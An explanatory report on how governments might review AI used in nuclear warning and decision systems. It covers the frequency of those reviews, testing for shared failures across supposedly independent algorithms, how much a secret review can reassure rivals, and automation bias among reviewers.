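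In February 2026, five organisations, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, issued the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use of a Nuclear Weapon*, which calls on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards, possibly through internal reviews, and names AI in warning and decision-making as a danger. A government could do this alone, without a treaty or inspections. That is an advantage because international limits on nuclear AI are unlikely when nobody can verify them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

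In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed reviews designed for AI. It questioned whether reviewers could still assume that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can validate them and that human judgement remains central. It also warned that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand AI. A useful review would need people from both groups, who would need access to secret systems and permission to criticise them.

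The biggest weakness of these reviews may be how rarely they happen. About thirty years passed between the two American reviews. If engineers updated a program monthly, even a review every five years would examine only one version in sixty. A government would need to make smaller checks of software after every important change, as well as occasional large reviews.

In such checks, reviewers could look for the failures that voting hides by feeding the same false data to all the algorithms and counting how often they go wrong together, or by tracing how many supposedly separate systems depend on one supplier. They could find common causes this way but could not prove that none remained. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one error in 1,200 had a common cause, they would need to examine about 3,600 errors from one algorithm and find no shared ones. If the algorithm made one error per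 1,000 trials, this would take about 3.6 million trials, the same number needed to test a single machine to the same standard.

Secrecy limits how much a review can reassure a rival. France publishes the outline of its system, including the separation between the people who carry out nuclear missions and those who oversee security, and it reports to its parliament. Berghofer thinks other states could do the same without revealing secrets. Such disclosure would show that somebody is checking, but a rival worried about automated launch would want to see the rules in the software, which no government is likely to publish.

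Reviewers may soon use AI to read millions of lines of code. Stein, who studies safety reviews of civilian nuclear plants, warns that experts who receive an AI's assessment first tend to check less and consider fewer explanations. In one medical study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy by about three to four percentage points, while biased advice lowered it by 11, and explaining the AI's advice barely helped. A review team could protect itself by having some members examine the system before they see the AI's findings, and by using a different model from the one the designers used.
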